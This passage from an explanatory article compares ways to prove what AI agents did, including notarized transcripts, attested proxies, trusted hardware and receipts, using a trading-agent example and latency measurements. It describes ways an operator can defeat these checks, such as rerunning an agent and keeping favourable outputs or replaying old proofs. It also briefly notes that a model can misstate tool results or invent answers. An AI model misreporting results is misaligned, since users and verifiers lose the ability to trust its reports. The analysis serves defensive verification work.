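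The combined proof is only as strong as its weakest component. An operator who extracts the attestation key for one tool's hardware can feed the agent false results through that tool, however strong the other proofs are. Similarly, Zhou proves that one unverifiable agent in the middle of a chain of agents breaks the verification of every agent after it.

Grigor and colleagues recommend different proofs for different components.

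| Component | Suggested proof | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model on another company's servers | Notarized transcript | The company changes nothing, and the notary can't read private prompts or access keys |
| A public data service | Attested proxy | It is fast, and public data needs no secrecy |
| A model or tool on the operator's machine | Trusted hardware | It covers the computation itself |
| A small calculation | Zero-knowledge proof | The proof is short enough to produce |

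An attested proxy is a program that runs in trusted hardware, fetches data from a service and signs what it receives. It handles the data unencrypted, so a flaw in the hardware could expose any secrets the data contains.

The researchers then measured how many seconds a message took with each method, repeating messages of a fixed size over a 32-round session.

| Model | Direct call | Attested proxy | Notarized, first message | Notarized, 32nd message |
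|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

Grigor and colleagues report that notarized calls typically take less than three times as long as direct ones. First messages took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long, but by the 32nd message the ratio ranged from 1.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 7.9 for Ministral 3B. A whole notarized session with Claude Haiku 4.5 took 136 seconds. If every direct call took 1.8 seconds, the same session would take about 58 seconds without notarization, a ratio of 2.4. The reported figure is therefore fair for an average message to Claude Haiku 4.5, but too low for late messages to fast models.

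Notarized calls get slower as a conversation grows because each request repeats the whole conversation. The added time depends on the amount of text rather than the size of the model, so an agent could limit the slowdown by summarizing older messages. The researchers also saved time by preparing the next connection while the current one was in use. Their simpler design, which used one long connection, reached the notary's capacity after six messages.

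### From a price to a trade

To demonstrate VET, Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent named VeriTrade. It uses an attested proxy to get prices from the data service CoinGecko and signs of market sentiment from the prediction market Polymarket. Claude Haiku 4.5 decides what to trade, with notarized transcripts as proof of its decisions, and the agent places orders on CoW Swap, a decentralized exchange. Suppose CoinGecko reports that the digital currency ether costs $3,000, and the agent decides to buy.

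| Step | What the proof shows | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| CoinGecko calculates the price | Nothing | That $3,000 is correct |
| The proxy fetches the price | CoinGecko's server sent "3,000" | That the price is current |
| The runtime puts the price in a prompt | The visible part of the prompt follows the rules in the identity document | What any hidden part contains |
| The model replies "buy" | Anthropic's server sent this reply | That Anthropic ran the model it named |
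| The runtime places the order | The order matches the reply | That the operator hasn't withheld other decisions |

Decisions took an average of 5.8 seconds with notarized model calls and 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through the proxy. Grigor and colleagues chose the slower method because model calls contain an access key and may contain a private prompt. But hiding the prompt can weaken the proof, because a hidden sentence such as "always recommend buying" could determine the trade. A verifier who can't read the prompt needs some other proof that all of it follows the rules.

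The second row doesn't show how old the price is, because VET doesn't prevent operators from reusing old proofs. An operator could present Monday's price and decision as current on Tuesday. The researchers suggest adding cryptographic timestamps or public random numbers that nobody could have predicted.

### Authentic but false

Suppose CoinGecko mistakenly returns $300 instead of $3,000. The proxy correctly attests that CoinGecko sent "300", the notary signs the model's decision to buy at that price, and the order matches the decision. Every proof is valid, but the agent bought based on a wrong price.

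Like VET, DECO assumes that outside servers behave correctly, so it treats a server's response as the truth. These methods establish **authenticity**, meaning that the data came unaltered from its stated source, but whether the data is true depends on that source.

Zhang and colleagues suggest asking several independent verifiers and accepting the majority's answer. This protects against a dishonest verifier, but not against an error that all of them get from CoinGecko. To catch that, the agent needs a price from an independent source, with a proof of origin so that the operator can't invent it.

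### Withheld and repeated runs

VET authenticates the outputs that an operator reveals, but it can't force the operator to reveal all of them. Models behave partly at random, so an operator who wants a particular decision can run the agent repeatedly and keep the run that produces it. If the model replies "buy" in 10% of runs, the chance of getting at least one such reply in 20 runs is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

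At about 6 seconds per run, this takes two minutes. The operator then publishes one "buy" decision with a valid proof. Grigor and colleagues therefore say that VET authenticates an agent's outputs but doesn't make the agent independent of its operator. An operator can also influence the agent by choosing when to run it or delaying its output.

Receipts from the model's provider could help. If Anthropic signed a receipt for every call and published it in a complete log, the other 19 runs would appear there, unless the operator had made them from a different account. Outsiders could then see that the operator had rerun the agent, even if they couldn't read the unpublished decisions.

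### Light receipts and heavy proofs

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* argues that interactive assistants need lightweight receipts, such as those of NabaOS, more than zero-knowledge proofs, which are far slower. It also points out that a model can run exactly as specified and still make up an answer, in which case a proof of the computation would still be valid.

This is a good argument for a user who trusts the operator and worries about the model's mistakes. It doesn't help the bank, which can't rely on receipts that the applicant signs. The comparison also overstates how long proof against an operator has to take, since notarized transcripts usually take seconds rather than minutes.

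| Threat | Receipts signed by the runtime | Proofs that don't rely on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| The model misstates a tool result | Catch many cases | Preserve the evidence, but someone still has to compare the texts |
| The operator changes a tool result | No protection, because the operator can sign the changed version | Notarized transcripts and attested proxies expose the change |
| The operator swaps the model | No protection | Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs expose the swap if they cover the model |
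| The data source sends a false value | No protection | No protection |
| The operator withholds some runs | No protection | No protection without a complete outside log |

The bank faces all of the first three threats, so it needs both kinds of check. It could require notarized transcripts of the sales data and the model's reply, then use ordinary software to compare the revenue in the reply with the sum of the sales. A few extra seconds per call matter little for a large loan. For someone who asks an assistant how many emails Alice sent, a receipt from the runtime is probably enough.
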